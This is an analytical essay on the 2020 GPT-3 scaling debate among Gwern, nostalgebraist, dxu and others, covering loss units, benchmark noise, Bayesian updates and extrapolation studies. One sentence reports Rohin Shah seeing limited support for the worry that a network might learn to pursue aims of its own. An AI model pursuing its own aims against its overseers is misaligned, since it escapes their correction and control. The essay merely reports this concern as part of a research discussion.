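Gwern distinguished a strong and a weak form of the scaling hypothesis. The strong form, which he attributed to OpenAI, holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on varied data. He attributed the weak form to DeepMind, which he said expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammalian brain piece by piece. Researchers would have to invent each piece, even if it might also need a great deal of computing power.

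When Gwern became interested in AI in 2004, the strong form of the scaling hypothesis struck him as numerology, but by 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." He gave much of the credit to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who forecast in 1998 that affordable computers would match the power of a human brain in the 2020s and that AI progress would speed up as they neared that power. In this view, many good ideas had failed only because computers were too slow.

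One of Gwern's examples comes from Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. When Norvig was a graduate student in about 1981, he and his classmates built a neural network and gave it a real problem. It ran overnight and for another day without finding a solution, so they gave up and returned to other methods. Gwern estimated that a 2020 graphics chip could do the same computation in under a millisecond. The story shows how researchers could have abandoned a sound method too early, though more computing power alone may not have been enough to make it work. Norvig also mentioned better data and several improvements to the algorithms.

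Gwern argued that anyone with enough money could follow OpenAI, but he predicted that few would. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In October 2020 he noted that, 152 days on, nobody had trained a comparable model larger than the 17-billion-parameter one that preceded GPT-3. An arms race did follow later. In the original text he had also asked whether people would soon be calmly discussing models a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and images and placed at the core of agents that plan and write code, and the answer in an editor's note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes."

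### From letter frequencies to reasoning

The pretraining thesis is Gwern's explanation of why a program that predicts text should become intelligent. He follows a model through its training and asks what it must learn next to lower its loss, which he measures in bits per character. A model that gives the right character a probability of one half has a loss of one bit on that character. He based his loss figures on watching small networks that predict text letter by letter, and he offered them only as illustrations.

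An untrained model guesses at random among the 256 values that computers commonly use to store a character, which gives a loss of 8 bits per character. The model soon learns that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears about every five characters. This alone lowers the loss to about 5 bits, though the output is still gibberish. Next it learns punctuation, plurals, and which words exist, so it can finish a word from its beginning. The loss is now 3 or 4 bits, and the samples contain correctly spelled words in a meaningless order.

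After that there is little left to gain within words, so the model has to learn which words tend to appear together, such as nautical terms in sea stories. After "Jefferson", the name "Washington" becomes more likely, so the model should put some probability on a "W" and, if the "W" appears, nearly all of it on "ashington". This takes the loss below 3 bits. Next the model has to learn word order. In "Jefferson was President after...", the word "after" helps determine which name comes next, and a model that has learned this may be down to 2 bits. Programs that only count which words follow which begin to fall behind here, because they can't keep track of an open bracket that has to close many words later, for example.

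From this point, even a tiny reduction in the loss requires the model to know a lot. Gwern's example is a sentence about someone named Janelle, who ate some ice cream "because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has no idea whether to write "he" or "she" loses one bit on that choice. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once.

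Once the loss is between 1 and 2 bits per character, the samples sound human for a few sentences. In the mistakes that remain, a character who was alive is dead ten sentences later, or an essay wanders away from its conclusion. Each of these adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the average loss. Gwern estimates that people can predict text at about 0.7 bits per character. He attributes the remaining gap of 0.4 or more to everything the model still gets wrong, including cause and effect, everyday physics, logic, and what each guest at a dinner party knows about the others' schemes. He writes that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction", because the easy patterns are used up and a model can lower its loss further only by getting these things right.

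Gwern compares the last fractions of a bit of a language model's loss to the rare decisions that shape a person's life. Most of what people do is as routine as picking up a mug or walking down stairs, and nearly everyone can do it, but one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. An improvement that barely changes the average may therefore matter a great deal if it falls on the hard cases. He had also noticed that the last small reductions in loss seemed to improve a model's samples substantially, though he gave no measurements of this.

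### Why a model would give up its shortcuts

The argument has an obvious gap, because a model could keep lowering its loss by memorising more facts and phrases without ever learning to reason. Gwern accepts that networks memorise at first, and writes that "neural nets are lazy". His proposed solution is to make the data so large and varied that memorising is no longer an effective way to lower the loss.

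Arithmetic shows how this might work. A network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space it would take to encode a general method of addition. On a small dataset, storing the sums is easier, so training will produce that solution first. A dataset as large as GPT-3's contains far too many sums to store. Once encoding the method takes less space than storing the sums, the model may switch to it quite suddenly. Gwern thought that in-context learning arose similarly, because the text contains so many slightly different tasks that a general ability to pick them up takes less space than a separate solution for each. He guessed that GPT-2 had been too small for this, or that OpenAI had not trained it for long enough.

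This was a hypothesis about GPT-3, and Gwern had not looked inside the model to test it. He supported it with results from other systems. In CoinRun, a video game whose levels a program generates, agents trained on hundreds of levels memorised those levels individually and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind had found that networks with memory, trained by reward on a series of related tasks, learned to learn regardless of their exact design, and said, "You can't stop it". Both examples show that variety can push a network away from memorising, but they involve training by reward on a family of similar tasks, and ordinary text is much less orderly.

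### Gwern's own doubts

For years Gwern had not found the pretraining thesis convincing. He called it "logically impeccable" but wrote that it felt like a magic trick, in which some information theory and a human benchmark suddenly turn into intelligence. The thesis implied that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that anyone could build one. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that could solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe to run.

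Gwern listed several ways scaling might fail. There might not be enough text in the world for subtle things like logical reasoning to stand out from the noise. The models might be far too small. The architecture might be unable to represent abstractions, so that performance would level off however large the model grew. Or the model might use all its extra capacity on surface patterns and trivia and never learn to reason.

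GPT-3 changed his mind. "But apparently, it would've worked fine", he wrote. This was a stronger claim than the results could support. They showed that none of these obstacles had stopped progress by 175 billion parameters, but one of them might still stop it at a slightly larger size. GPT-3's trouble with everyday physics and with comparing sentences was consistent with that possibility. Gwern was more careful about the future. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do, and when he asked what larger models would learn, he answered "I don't know." In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record about which abilities would appear at which size.

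In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (2021) quoted these doubts and accepted most of the argument behind the scaling hypothesis. Nostalgebraist agreed that the loss would keep falling as developers added computing power and data, that it might fall to the level of pure noise, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. The disagreement was about how quickly this would happen. The trend matters now if a noticeably smarter model takes ten times the computing power, but if it takes 10^100 times as much, the theory may be right and still have no practical consequences. Nostalgebraist thought the enthusiasts' whole case for fast progress rested on GPT-3 being meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, and was not persuaded that it was.

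### Did GPT-3 halve the loss?

Gwern tried to put numbers on the next step. Brown and colleagues had fitted a formula to their chart of loss against computing power:

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Raising 3,640 to the power −0.048 gives 0.675, and multiplying that by 2.57 gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much computation, C is 3.64 million and the loss is 1.24, or 28% lower.

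Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss. The comparison seems to mix units. The GPT-2 figure came from a chart that showed a perplexity of about 10, meaning that the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and Gwern used base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. But the formula that gives 1.73 for GPT-3 appears to use natural logarithms, which give a loss in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. Kaplan and colleagues state their losses in nats, and their own formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3's computing budget, almost the same as 1.73. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.30.

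| Model | Loss per token, in nats | In bits | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | |
| GPT-3, from the formula | 1.73 | 2.50 | 25% lower |
| A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's computation, from the formula | 1.24 | 1.80 | 28% lower |

So the loss fell by about a quarter, though this figure is rough because the test texts differ. GPT-2's loss is for held-out pages from its own collection of web text, and GPT-3's is for held-out text from a broader mixture. Brown and colleagues also report two tests on which both models faced the same text. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of English older than the modern web, perplexity fell from 35.8 to 20.5, which is a 16% fall in loss. On the final words of the LAMBADA passages, perplexity without examples fell from 8.6 to 3.0, so the loss did fall by about half on that test.

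The correction doesn't weaken Gwern's argument and may help it. He had asked what another 30% reduction would bring, given how much GPT-3 had gained from a 50% reduction. In consistent units, the next thousandfold increase in computation should bring a slightly larger proportional reduction than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

It was much less certain that the curve would continue that far. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas eventually contradict each other. Their rule for allocating computing power adds data so slowly that the predicted loss eventually falls below what that amount of data should allow. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7 nats, though the computation figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they expected the trend to break down at or before that point. They speculated that a model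 at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3 had already used over a third of the estimated 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and Gwern's hypothetical model would use about 360 times that estimate. But the contradiction comes from how slowly the rule adds data, so it was not necessarily a limit on language models in general.

Gwern's comparison with people is the weakest part of the calculation. From scattered figures for two tests, he guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. If so, matching people would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation under the formula, at a cost of about $10 trillion in 2020. He called this extrapolation irresponsible. It also fits badly with the human figure of 0.7 bits per character in his pretraining argument. GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is 2.5 bits, or 0.58 bits per character at the 4.3 characters per token that Kaplan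 and colleagues report for their web text. That is already better than the human figure, yet Gwern did not think that GPT-3 understood text as well as people do. The human estimates come from people guessing letters in other texts, so the numbers may not be comparable, but then 0.7 bits can't mark the point at which nobody could deny that a model understands.

### Counting good poems

Since the loss was so hard to interpret, Gwern also used a more direct measure. After the paper came out, he estimated, for a collection of GPT-3's creative writing, how many samples he had to read to find one worth sharing. With the smallest GPT-2 it had taken a few hundred poems, and with the largest 50 to 100. With GPT-3, once he had a good prompt, it took about five, and perhaps as few as three. He called this a twentyfold improvement.

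Gwern's method was informal, but it would take a lot of bias to turn one good poem in fifty into one in five. He was the only judge, he knew which model had written each poem, and he had worked on the prompt until it suited GPT-3. But he had also fine-tuned GPT-2 for his earlier poetry, and he used GPT-3 without fine-tuning.

Nostalgebraist saw why someone would want this ratio but thought it left out what kind of mistakes remained. In the draft, nostalgebraist compares it to a mark of 50% on a mathematics test. One student might know how to do half the problems and be stumped by the rest. Another might know how to do them all but get tired halfway through. People expect failures like these, and such failures are why a mark is some guide to what a student understands. But a student could also fail at random, or solve a problem worded "find X" and fail the same one worded "solve for X". Stranger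 still, a student could make one slip and then keep making it to stay in character as someone who gets this wrong. In nostalgebraist's experience, language models failed in these last three ways all the time, and the failures did not become more sensible as they became rarer.

Nostalgebraist cited a GPT-3 sample that begins as a nearly word-for-word copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The plot summary then becomes incoherent. Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing, and the text ends as a cheerful film review that calls the story very humorous. Nostalgebraist admitted having to search through many unobjectionable samples to find one this bad, but argued that no human author would have written it, even as a joke.

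This is a good objection to using the ratio as a measure of understanding, but like the ratio, it rests on one reader's impressions. Sorting the errors of small and large models by kind would have been a better test, but neither of them reported doing that. The kind of error hardly mattered for Gwern's purpose, because he threw the failures away. It matters much more to someone who wants to use a model's output without reading it first.

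## Whether confirming a known trend was important news

Nostalgebraist and the post's critics agreed that OpenAI had built a much bigger GPT-2, and that it had improved in roughly the way earlier models had when they were made larger. They disagreed about how much this should change anyone's mind.

In the most upvoted comment under nostalgebraist's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of the criticism amounted to calling the GPT-3 paper a rehash of the GPT-2 paper. He read the GPT-2 paper as a forecast that bigger versions of the same design would show "more and more impressive and general capabilities", and he thought OpenAI had now confirmed it.

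That forecast was mostly implicit in Radford and colleagues' finding that scores rose with size. Kaplan and colleagues made a firmer one, and their formula for the loss held up for a model more than a hundred times larger than any they had trained. This was an impressive success, but they had forecast only the loss, not how well the model would answer questions or do arithmetic.

### A demand for predictions

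Nostalgebraist had said that few-shot prompting did not sound promising, given past experience of machine learning. The commenter dxu replied with a "smell test", asking what that experience would have led nostalgebraist to predict, in advance, about a model with 175 billion parameters. If nostalgebraist had no clear answer, dxu could see the review only as hindsight bias.

Nostalgebraist thought the question was beside the point, because the appeal to experience had been about whether GPT-3's abilities sounded useful, not about predicting them. A new technique's value can be obvious at once, as BERT's was. dxu answered that this confused how useful a result is with how informative it is. The BERT paper introduced a better training method, so judging it by its usefulness was fair. The GPT-3 paper applied an existing method at a size nobody had tried, and people could still learn a lot about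 the next model from one too expensive for anyone to use.

dxu was right to insist on this distinction, but nostalgebraist also answered the question by extrapolating from GPT-2 and three larger models: Nvidia's Megatron-LM (8.3 billion parameters), Google's T5 (11 billion) and Microsoft's T-NLG (17 billion).

| What nostalgebraist would have expected | Grounds | What Brown and colleagues found |
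|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of text | The run of ever larger models from GPT-2 to T-NLG | Loss kept close to the power law |
| Better task scores with fine-tuning | T5's success on SuperGLUE | They did not fine-tune GPT-3 |
| Better task scores without fine-tuning | GPT-2's zero-shot scores had risen with size | Scores rose on average, but very unevenly |
| Fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks | None stated | Mostly so, with exceptions such as TriviaQA |

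dxu was unimpressed, and called this "the trivial prediction that existing trends will persist to some (unknown) degree". A real prediction, for dxu, would rest on a view of how far language models were from human reasoning and of where their progress might flatten out. Nostalgebraist's list has no numbers in it, and its author wrote it after reading the results, so it can't do much to rebut a charge of hindsight.

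The charge of having made no forecast applies to nearly everyone. dxu wrote in the same exchange that neither nostalgebraist "nor anyone else" could have predicted what the benchmark curves would look like, and dxu had not published a forecast in the thread either. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively. Someone who made no forecast has equally little basis for claiming to be unsurprised and for claiming that the results confirmed a detailed theory.

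In March 2019, a month after GPT-2 appeared, one LessWrong user predicted GPT-3's size more accurately than its abilities. The user guessed that GPT-3 would arrive in 2020 with between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, trained on 400 gigabytes of text. All of that was about right (the filtered web text came to 570 gigabytes). The user also guessed, wrongly, that it would train on pictures and generate them from descriptions.

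Forecasts for the next models had the same weakness. *Predictions for GPT-N* extended the paper's task curves to larger sizes and concluded that about half the tested skills, including arithmetic and TriviaQA, would keep improving, while the other half would not improve much with size. It called the trend "unclear" for ANLI and another test of whether one sentence follows from another, where scores had moved in steps. The forecast was at least the kind of statement dxu was asking for, because later models could prove it wrong.

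### Expected and still informative

Even the most likely outcome can teach people a great deal if it was much more likely under one theory than under the other.

Suppose that in early 2020 someone gives a 60% chance to scaling continuing to work well beyond existing models and a 40% chance to its being about to stall. If scaling works, a smooth result at 175 billion parameters is very likely, say 90%. If a stall is close, a smooth result is still possible, because the stall might come slightly later, but it is much less likely, say 15%. The chance of seeing a smooth result is then:

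0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60

So this person expects the smooth result, if only modestly. Once it arrives, the chance that scaling works is the share of that 0.60 that came from the "works" case:

0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90

The smooth result was more likely than not, but it still raised the person's confidence that scaling would work from 60% to 90%, because it was six times as likely if scaling worked as if it didn't. Someone who was already 95% sure had very little left to learn from the same evidence, which would raise their confidence to about 99%.

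This largely explains the quarrel. Nostalgebraist had written as though everyone were in the second position, and later conceded there had never been such a consensus. Gwern had been closer to the first, since he had suspected that the curves were beginning to bend. His doubt was reasonable at the time, because even Kaplan and colleagues expected their trend to break down eventually, possibly at only a few times the computing power that GPT-3 used.

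The 15% figure is questionable, though, because it depends on the assumption that any stall would probably have shown up by 175 billion parameters. Someone who thinks scaling could easily stall at one trillion or ten trillion parameters should assign a much higher chance to GPT-3 fitting the trend even if a stall lay ahead. If that chance is 50%, the same result raises the first person's estimate only from 60% to 73%. The paper was strong evidence that scaling had not yet stalled, but weaker evidence that it would keep working over the next thousandfold increase.

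### The updates people reported

A few commenters under nostalgebraist's post gave probabilities. One had gone from 60% to 90% confidence that language models could be scaled up, and from about 20% to 30% that the world was "within 5 years of some sort of transformative AI". The commenter wrote that their gut feeling had changed more than these numbers. They had known of some of the earlier large models and were already fairly confident, but "deep down" had expected a catch that would stop easy scaling from going much further or leading to anything interestingly new.

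The two updates are consistent if transformative AI within five years required scaling to work. In that case, because the probability that scaling would work rose by half, the probability of transformative AI should also rise by half, from 20% to 30%. The commenter did not say that this was the reasoning. The commenter also did not define "transformative", so nobody can clearly judge the five-year forecast now that the five years are up.

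Another commenter drew a much bigger conclusion, raising their estimate of the chance that "scaling current techniques will get us to Superintelligence" from under 30% to over 60%. They cited the sudden improvements on some tasks, which dxu had listed, and GPT-3's arithmetic, since they had tried many ways of getting GPT-2 to do basic sums and had always failed. They also predicted that a model 10 to 100 times bigger would almost certainly be able to use calculus and trigonometry in a human-like way, given a few examples.

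An update of that size is hard to justify from this paper. It requires GPT-3's results to be at least three and a half times as likely if scaling leads to superintelligence as if it doesn't. But there are many ways scaling could stop working long before superintelligence, even though a model of 175 billion parameters can learn three-digit addition. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter gave about a 10% chance that merely scaling existing architectures would produce even AGI. The commenters' remaining disagreement had little to do with whether the scaling trend had changed.

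### Writing against the hype

Nostalgebraist took a harsh tone in the post to counter the hype that the paper's name would bring. The harshness had little to do with probabilities. Apart from the name, Nostalgebraist thought the GPT-3 paper was "a perfectly decent scaling-up-transformers paper".

One commenter found this annoying. The name had led them to expect something like GPT-2, "except one more", and OpenAI had delivered roughly that. If nostalgebraist had expected the paper to break the paradigm, the commenter thought that expectation was the mistake. The commenter's more serious objection was to managing hype at all. Readers can usually agree on what a paper contains, less easily on what it means, and less easily still on what other people will take it to mean. Two critics could agree on this paper's results and importance but disagree about whether to praise it, because they had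 different guesses about how excited everyone else would be. The commenter valued nostalgebraist as an expert with a particular taste in research, but liked the post less as an attempt to steer what a community believed.

Nostalgebraist accepted most of this but maintained that a paper reporting only better text prediction and better zero-shot scores would not have needed the criticism. Brown and colleagues had presented few-shot learning as an exciting ability that fully emerged only at the new scale, and this supposed novelty had impressed people like Gwern and dxu. Nostalgebraist had foreseen that readers would be too impressed by it and wanted "fewer false beliefs", but admitted that the post should have said less about the name and more about few-shot learning.

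I think the commenter had the stronger argument. A reader deciding how far to move from 60% needs the critic's own estimate of the evidence, and can't work it out from a post whose tone the critic has adjusted to offset other people's likely overreaction.

### Other readers that summer

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, wrote in *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020) that he didn't know enough to settle the disagreement between Gwern and nostalgebraist. He considered both smart and broadly trusted both on AI, but they disagreed "pretty strongly" about what GPT-3 implied. He noted that the researchers were very open about having built the same thing but bigger, because they wanted to test how such networks scale. That partly answers nostalgebraist's first complaint, since an experiment on scaling has to hold most other things fixed.

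Rohin Shah, who wrote a digest of AI safety research called the Alignment Newsletter, thought the paper confirmed something more interesting than a known trend. He had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on sufficiently diverse tasks could produce a general ability to reason and adapt quickly to new ones, and in his draft for the newsletter he called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this. Like nostalgebraist, he was puzzled that a model should need 50 examples to work out that it was supposed to add, but he noted that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score. He also saw some support for the worry that a network might learn to pursue aims of its own, though only in the limited sense that networks seemed able to learn general reasoning.

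Shah's *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities* (2021) gave a reason to discount the scores. It summarises work by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who pointed out that researchers often choose a prompt by trying it on many more labelled examples than the prompt contains. On one test of factual knowledge, the best of about a dozen prompts beat a random one by 5 or 6 percentage points. Choosing with only the handful of examples in the prompt recovered less than half of that gain, so Shah estimated that typical published results on such a test were 3 to 5 points too high. But the gap between good and random prompts was about the same at every model size. An error like that raises all the scores without making the trend steeper, so it weakens claims about how good GPT-3 was more than claims about the trend.

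Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, thought the news mattered mainly for how companies would respond to it. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published in July 2020, he defined an "overhang" as a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't realized it. He feared that the world was in one, and that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

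Jones's argument was mainly about money. He put GPT-3's cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. He called spending $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger "entirely plausible right now", if executives stopped thinking of language processing as blue-sky research. He doubted that most of the obstacles, from linking half a million chips to finding 10 trillion tokens of text, would last long. He was less sure about the results. If a model a thousand times larger did not obviously compete with people across a wide range of work, he expected progress to slow again.

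One reader replied that GPT-3 wasn't such strong evidence, since GPT-2 had already been a shock, and asked why Google, which had invented the transformer, would not have trained such a model privately. Another answered that Google and DeepMind didn't believe in scaling the way OpenAI did. About two years later, a commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* reported that both had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020". Jones's timetable of months was too short, but he was right that a result could matter a great deal by persuading people with money of something a few researchers already believed.

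### The argument again in 2021

In late 2021 GPT-3 became evidence in a larger dispute on LessWrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, expected AI to advance gradually enough for people to forecast it by extending trends. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, expected important abilities to arrive in jumps. Christiano said GPT-3 felt much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's.

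A commenter who agreed with Christiano posted a graph of the best results over time on the Penn Treebank, the older collection of English text. The graph showed a visible jump with GPT-3, but ordinary progress would have reached the same point in another year or two. The commenter suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people largely because OpenAI was good at marketing, but withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern objected that OpenAI had released the paper without even a tweet.

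Gwern's main objection was that the graph measured the wrong thing. He argued that people cared about GPT-3 because it could do things its predecessors couldn't, not because of its score on the Penn Treebank, and that a loss curve doesn't show the point at which a model stops being a toy and becomes useful. He imagined asking a forecaster who had only the curve at what loss a model would begin to learn from examples in its prompt, solve the Winograd schemas, or be able to break into computers. The forecaster could extend the curve but couldn't answer. Gwern also denied that trends continue by themselves. In his view, each trend is a series of separate advances that level off in turn, so it continues only if somebody finds the next advance. He therefore considered it news that somebody had.

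Yudkowsky took the same view of milestones, arguing that people want to know when humans will land on the moon and can't work that out from a smooth curve of brain size over the past million years. He admitted that this made it hard to bet against Christiano, because a statement like "GPT-3 became useful through prompting alone" is easy to make afterwards but hard to specify in advance. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast revenue, the jobs AI would do, or scores on any existing benchmark, and that if Yudkowsky thought these missed the point, he should propose something else measurable.

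The commenter with the graph made a fair defence of the gradual view, arguing that a failure to predict GPT-3's abilities counts against a theory only if its supporters had predicted something different, and that a theory based on extending trends does well when the trends hold. Gwern then asked whether anyone had said in 2018 what a model of GPT-2's size would do, and that learning from a prompt would follow with roughly another tenfold increase. The commenter answered "No", but added that this was a far more specific question than whether the measured scores were predictable. dxu had put a similar question to nostalgebraist, and the people who trusted the curves could not answer it either.

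Another participant compared the loss curve to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more numerous transistors on a chip. Nobody could have predicted the iPhone from a chart of transistor density, but the chart gave people good reason to expect more surprises of that size. This participant thought GPT-3's loss gave people the same reason to expect surprises from language models.

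## Whether falling loss brings steady gains on tasks

A model can get better at predicting text without getting better at arithmetic or at answering questions. Nostalgebraist and dxu's most detailed disagreement was over how closely these improvements are related. Both relied on the same appendix, in which Brown and colleagues plot the scores of all eight models on every task against model size, with separate lines for prompts with no examples, one example and several.

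### Flat, noisy and rising graphs

Nostalgebraist read the graphs as showing that few-shot performance on a large share of the tasks had almost stopped improving by 175 billion parameters and was still well below that of the fine-tuned systems. Nostalgebraist put WiC, ANLI, PIQA and OpenBookQA in this group, along with at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests and two more parts of SuperGLUE. On BoolQ, CB and WSC, also in SuperGLUE, the points were so scattered that the benefit of scale could have been large or close to zero. Nostalgebraist found the graphs more encouraging for COPA, ARC, Winogrande, many of the translation tests, the invented tasks, and tests that amount to predicting the next word or sentence.

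The label "flat" fits some of these tasks better than others. On WiC, all eight models had few-shot development scores between about 50% and 55%, and guessing would score 50%. On ReCoRD, which asks for a missing name in a news story, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 88.9% and GPT-3 scored 89.0%. But scores on OpenBookQA, the elementary science test, rose with nearly every increase in model size, from 37.0% for the smallest model to 60.8% at 13 billion parameters and 65.4% at 175 billion.

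dxu objected that a flat line has two possible explanations. The transformer design might be unsuited to the task, so that more parameters would hardly help. Or the task might need more than 175 billion parameters, in which case the score would shoot up at some larger size, like a phase change in physics. dxu saw no reason to prefer the explanation that blamed the design, and listed eight tasks on which something like a phase change had apparently already happened.

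On dxu's reading, scores on BoolQ, CB and the third round of ANLI were flat or erratic up to 13 billion parameters and then jumped at 175 billion. Scores on arithmetic and on removing inserted symbols rose sharply after 6.7 billion. RTE and WSC scores began to improve steadily after about 2.6 billion, and scores on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, jumped at 1.3 billion. Nostalgebraist had cited the uneven scores as a sign that the model lacked general reasoning. dxu thought they suggested the opposite, because transformers are not naturally suited to arithmetic and a larger one had learned it anyway.

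Nostalgebraist at first thought the point about phase changes was "fair and important", but after going back to the graphs decided that the jumps were obviously indistinguishable from noise. The SQuAD graph, for instance, looked like the other reading-comprehension graphs with more noise in it. Nostalgebraist then declined to argue further about how to read plots.

### Which jumps were real

A short calculation would have settled part of this, though neither of them did it in the thread. If a model would get a fraction p of all questions of some kind right, its score on a random sample of n such questions has a standard error of

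√(p(1 − p) / n)

The score will be within two standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The development set for CB, which asks whether a writer is committed to a claim, has only 56 questions. (Published descriptions usually give 57, but one of the models scored 8.93%, which is 5 out of 56.) At a score of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 56), or 6.1 percentage points. BoolQ has 3,270 questions, so its standard error at the same score is 0.8 points.

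The table compares GPT-3's few-shot scores with those of the next largest model. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors.

| Test | Questions | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 3,270 | 70.2% | 77.5% | 1.1 points |
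| CB: is the writer committed to a claim? | 56 | 66.1% | 82.1% | 8.1 points |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 277 | 60.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 points |
| WSC: what does a pronoun refer to? | 104 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 6.0 points |
| ANLI, round 3: a harder version of RTE | 1,500 | 34.5% | 40.2% | 1.8 points |
| Three-digit addition | 2,000 | 8.4% | 80.2% | 1.1 points |
| Removing inserted symbols from words | 10,000 | 27.3% | 67.2% | 0.6 points |

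The increases in addition, symbol removal and BoolQ are far too large to be sampling error. The ANLI increase is also too large. The seven smaller models scored between 32.7% and 36.0%, about the spread that guessing would produce, and GPT-3 was 5.7 points above their average. The RTE increase is three standard errors, so it is probably real, but the few-shot scores don't show the regular improvement that dxu described. They fall from 56.3% at 2.7 billion parameters to 49.5% at 6.7 billion before rising.

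The jump on CB could easily be due to chance. GPT-3 got nine more questions right than the 13-billion-parameter model, a gap of two standard errors. Chance alone produces a gap that large about once in twenty comparisons, and dxu had picked this graph out of more than forty. On WSC, the score rose from 49.0% at 1.3 billion parameters to 75.0% at 13 billion and was the same for GPT-3, so there was no jump at the end. The test has only 104 questions, too few to tell whether the earlier rise was sudden or gradual.

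SQuAD v2 has nearly 12,000 questions, so its sampling error is well under a point. That is too small to explain either the rise in the few-shot score from 44.9 at 760 million parameters to 58.7 at 1.3 billion or the fall to 55.9 at 2.7 billion. Something else must have moved the scores by about three points, perhaps luck in a model's training or in the choice of examples for the prompt. The sampling-error formula doesn't cover this kind of noise, so the ANLI result is somewhat less secure than it looks. The increases in addition and symbol removal are much too large for this noise to matter.

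So nostalgebraist was right about CB and WSC but wrong to dismiss dxu's whole list as noise. But a real increase is not necessarily a phase change. BoolQ scores rose by 9.7 points between 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, stayed flat up to 13 billion, and rose by 7.3 points at 175 billion. The last step made the model more than thirteen times larger, so the final rise was more gradual relative to model size than the early one. Of the eight tasks, only arithmetic, symbol removal and ANLI clearly show a score that stays low and then rises sharply.

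### Scores plotted against loss

Lukas Finnveden, who posts on LessWrong as Lanrian, identified the same three exceptions in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) by plotting scores against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than is efficient for a small model, so the small ones were unusually good for their size. A line through scores plotted against size would therefore understate how much a well-trained larger model could gain.

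Finnveden rescaled the few-shot scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible result. He then averaged them within 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension. In most categories, scores rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI.

Finnveden's averages also removed much of the sharp upturn at the end of Brown and colleagues' chart of average scores. That chart weighted every benchmark equally, so arithmetic, with ten benchmarks, counted for more than the typical category, which had four or five. When each category counted equally, GPT-3 scored about as well as expected from the smaller models' results. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and scrambling scores had risen sharply because these were narrow tasks, easy for a model that had found the trick.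 He concluded that scaling alone was less likely to bring big surprises across many tasks, and that the trend was less likely to stop suddenly.

Finnveden then extended the trends, mostly with S-shaped curves that start near guessing and level off near the maximum. He estimated that near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would take at least a thousand times more computation, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that a model would reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times more computation, for $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware might cut the latter cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within a decade. He expected such a model to automate many routine office tasks but probably not most human work.

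These projections bear on nostalgebraist's later doubt about whether models were getting smarter fast enough to matter. In the 2021 draft, nostalgebraist imagined a case in which most of the important abilities depended on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Finnveden's curves made this look unlikely for the skills tested in the GPT-3 paper, since those were already improving at losses that models had reached. The curves could not rule it out for skills the benchmarks did not test, such as long-term planning or original science.

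The first good test came in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added its scores to the old graph without refitting the curves and found that its average was "amusingly right-on-trend". Its SuperGLUE score was above the curve, and its ANLI score had risen impressively. Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend, while factual questions, pronoun puzzles and sentence completion were below trend.

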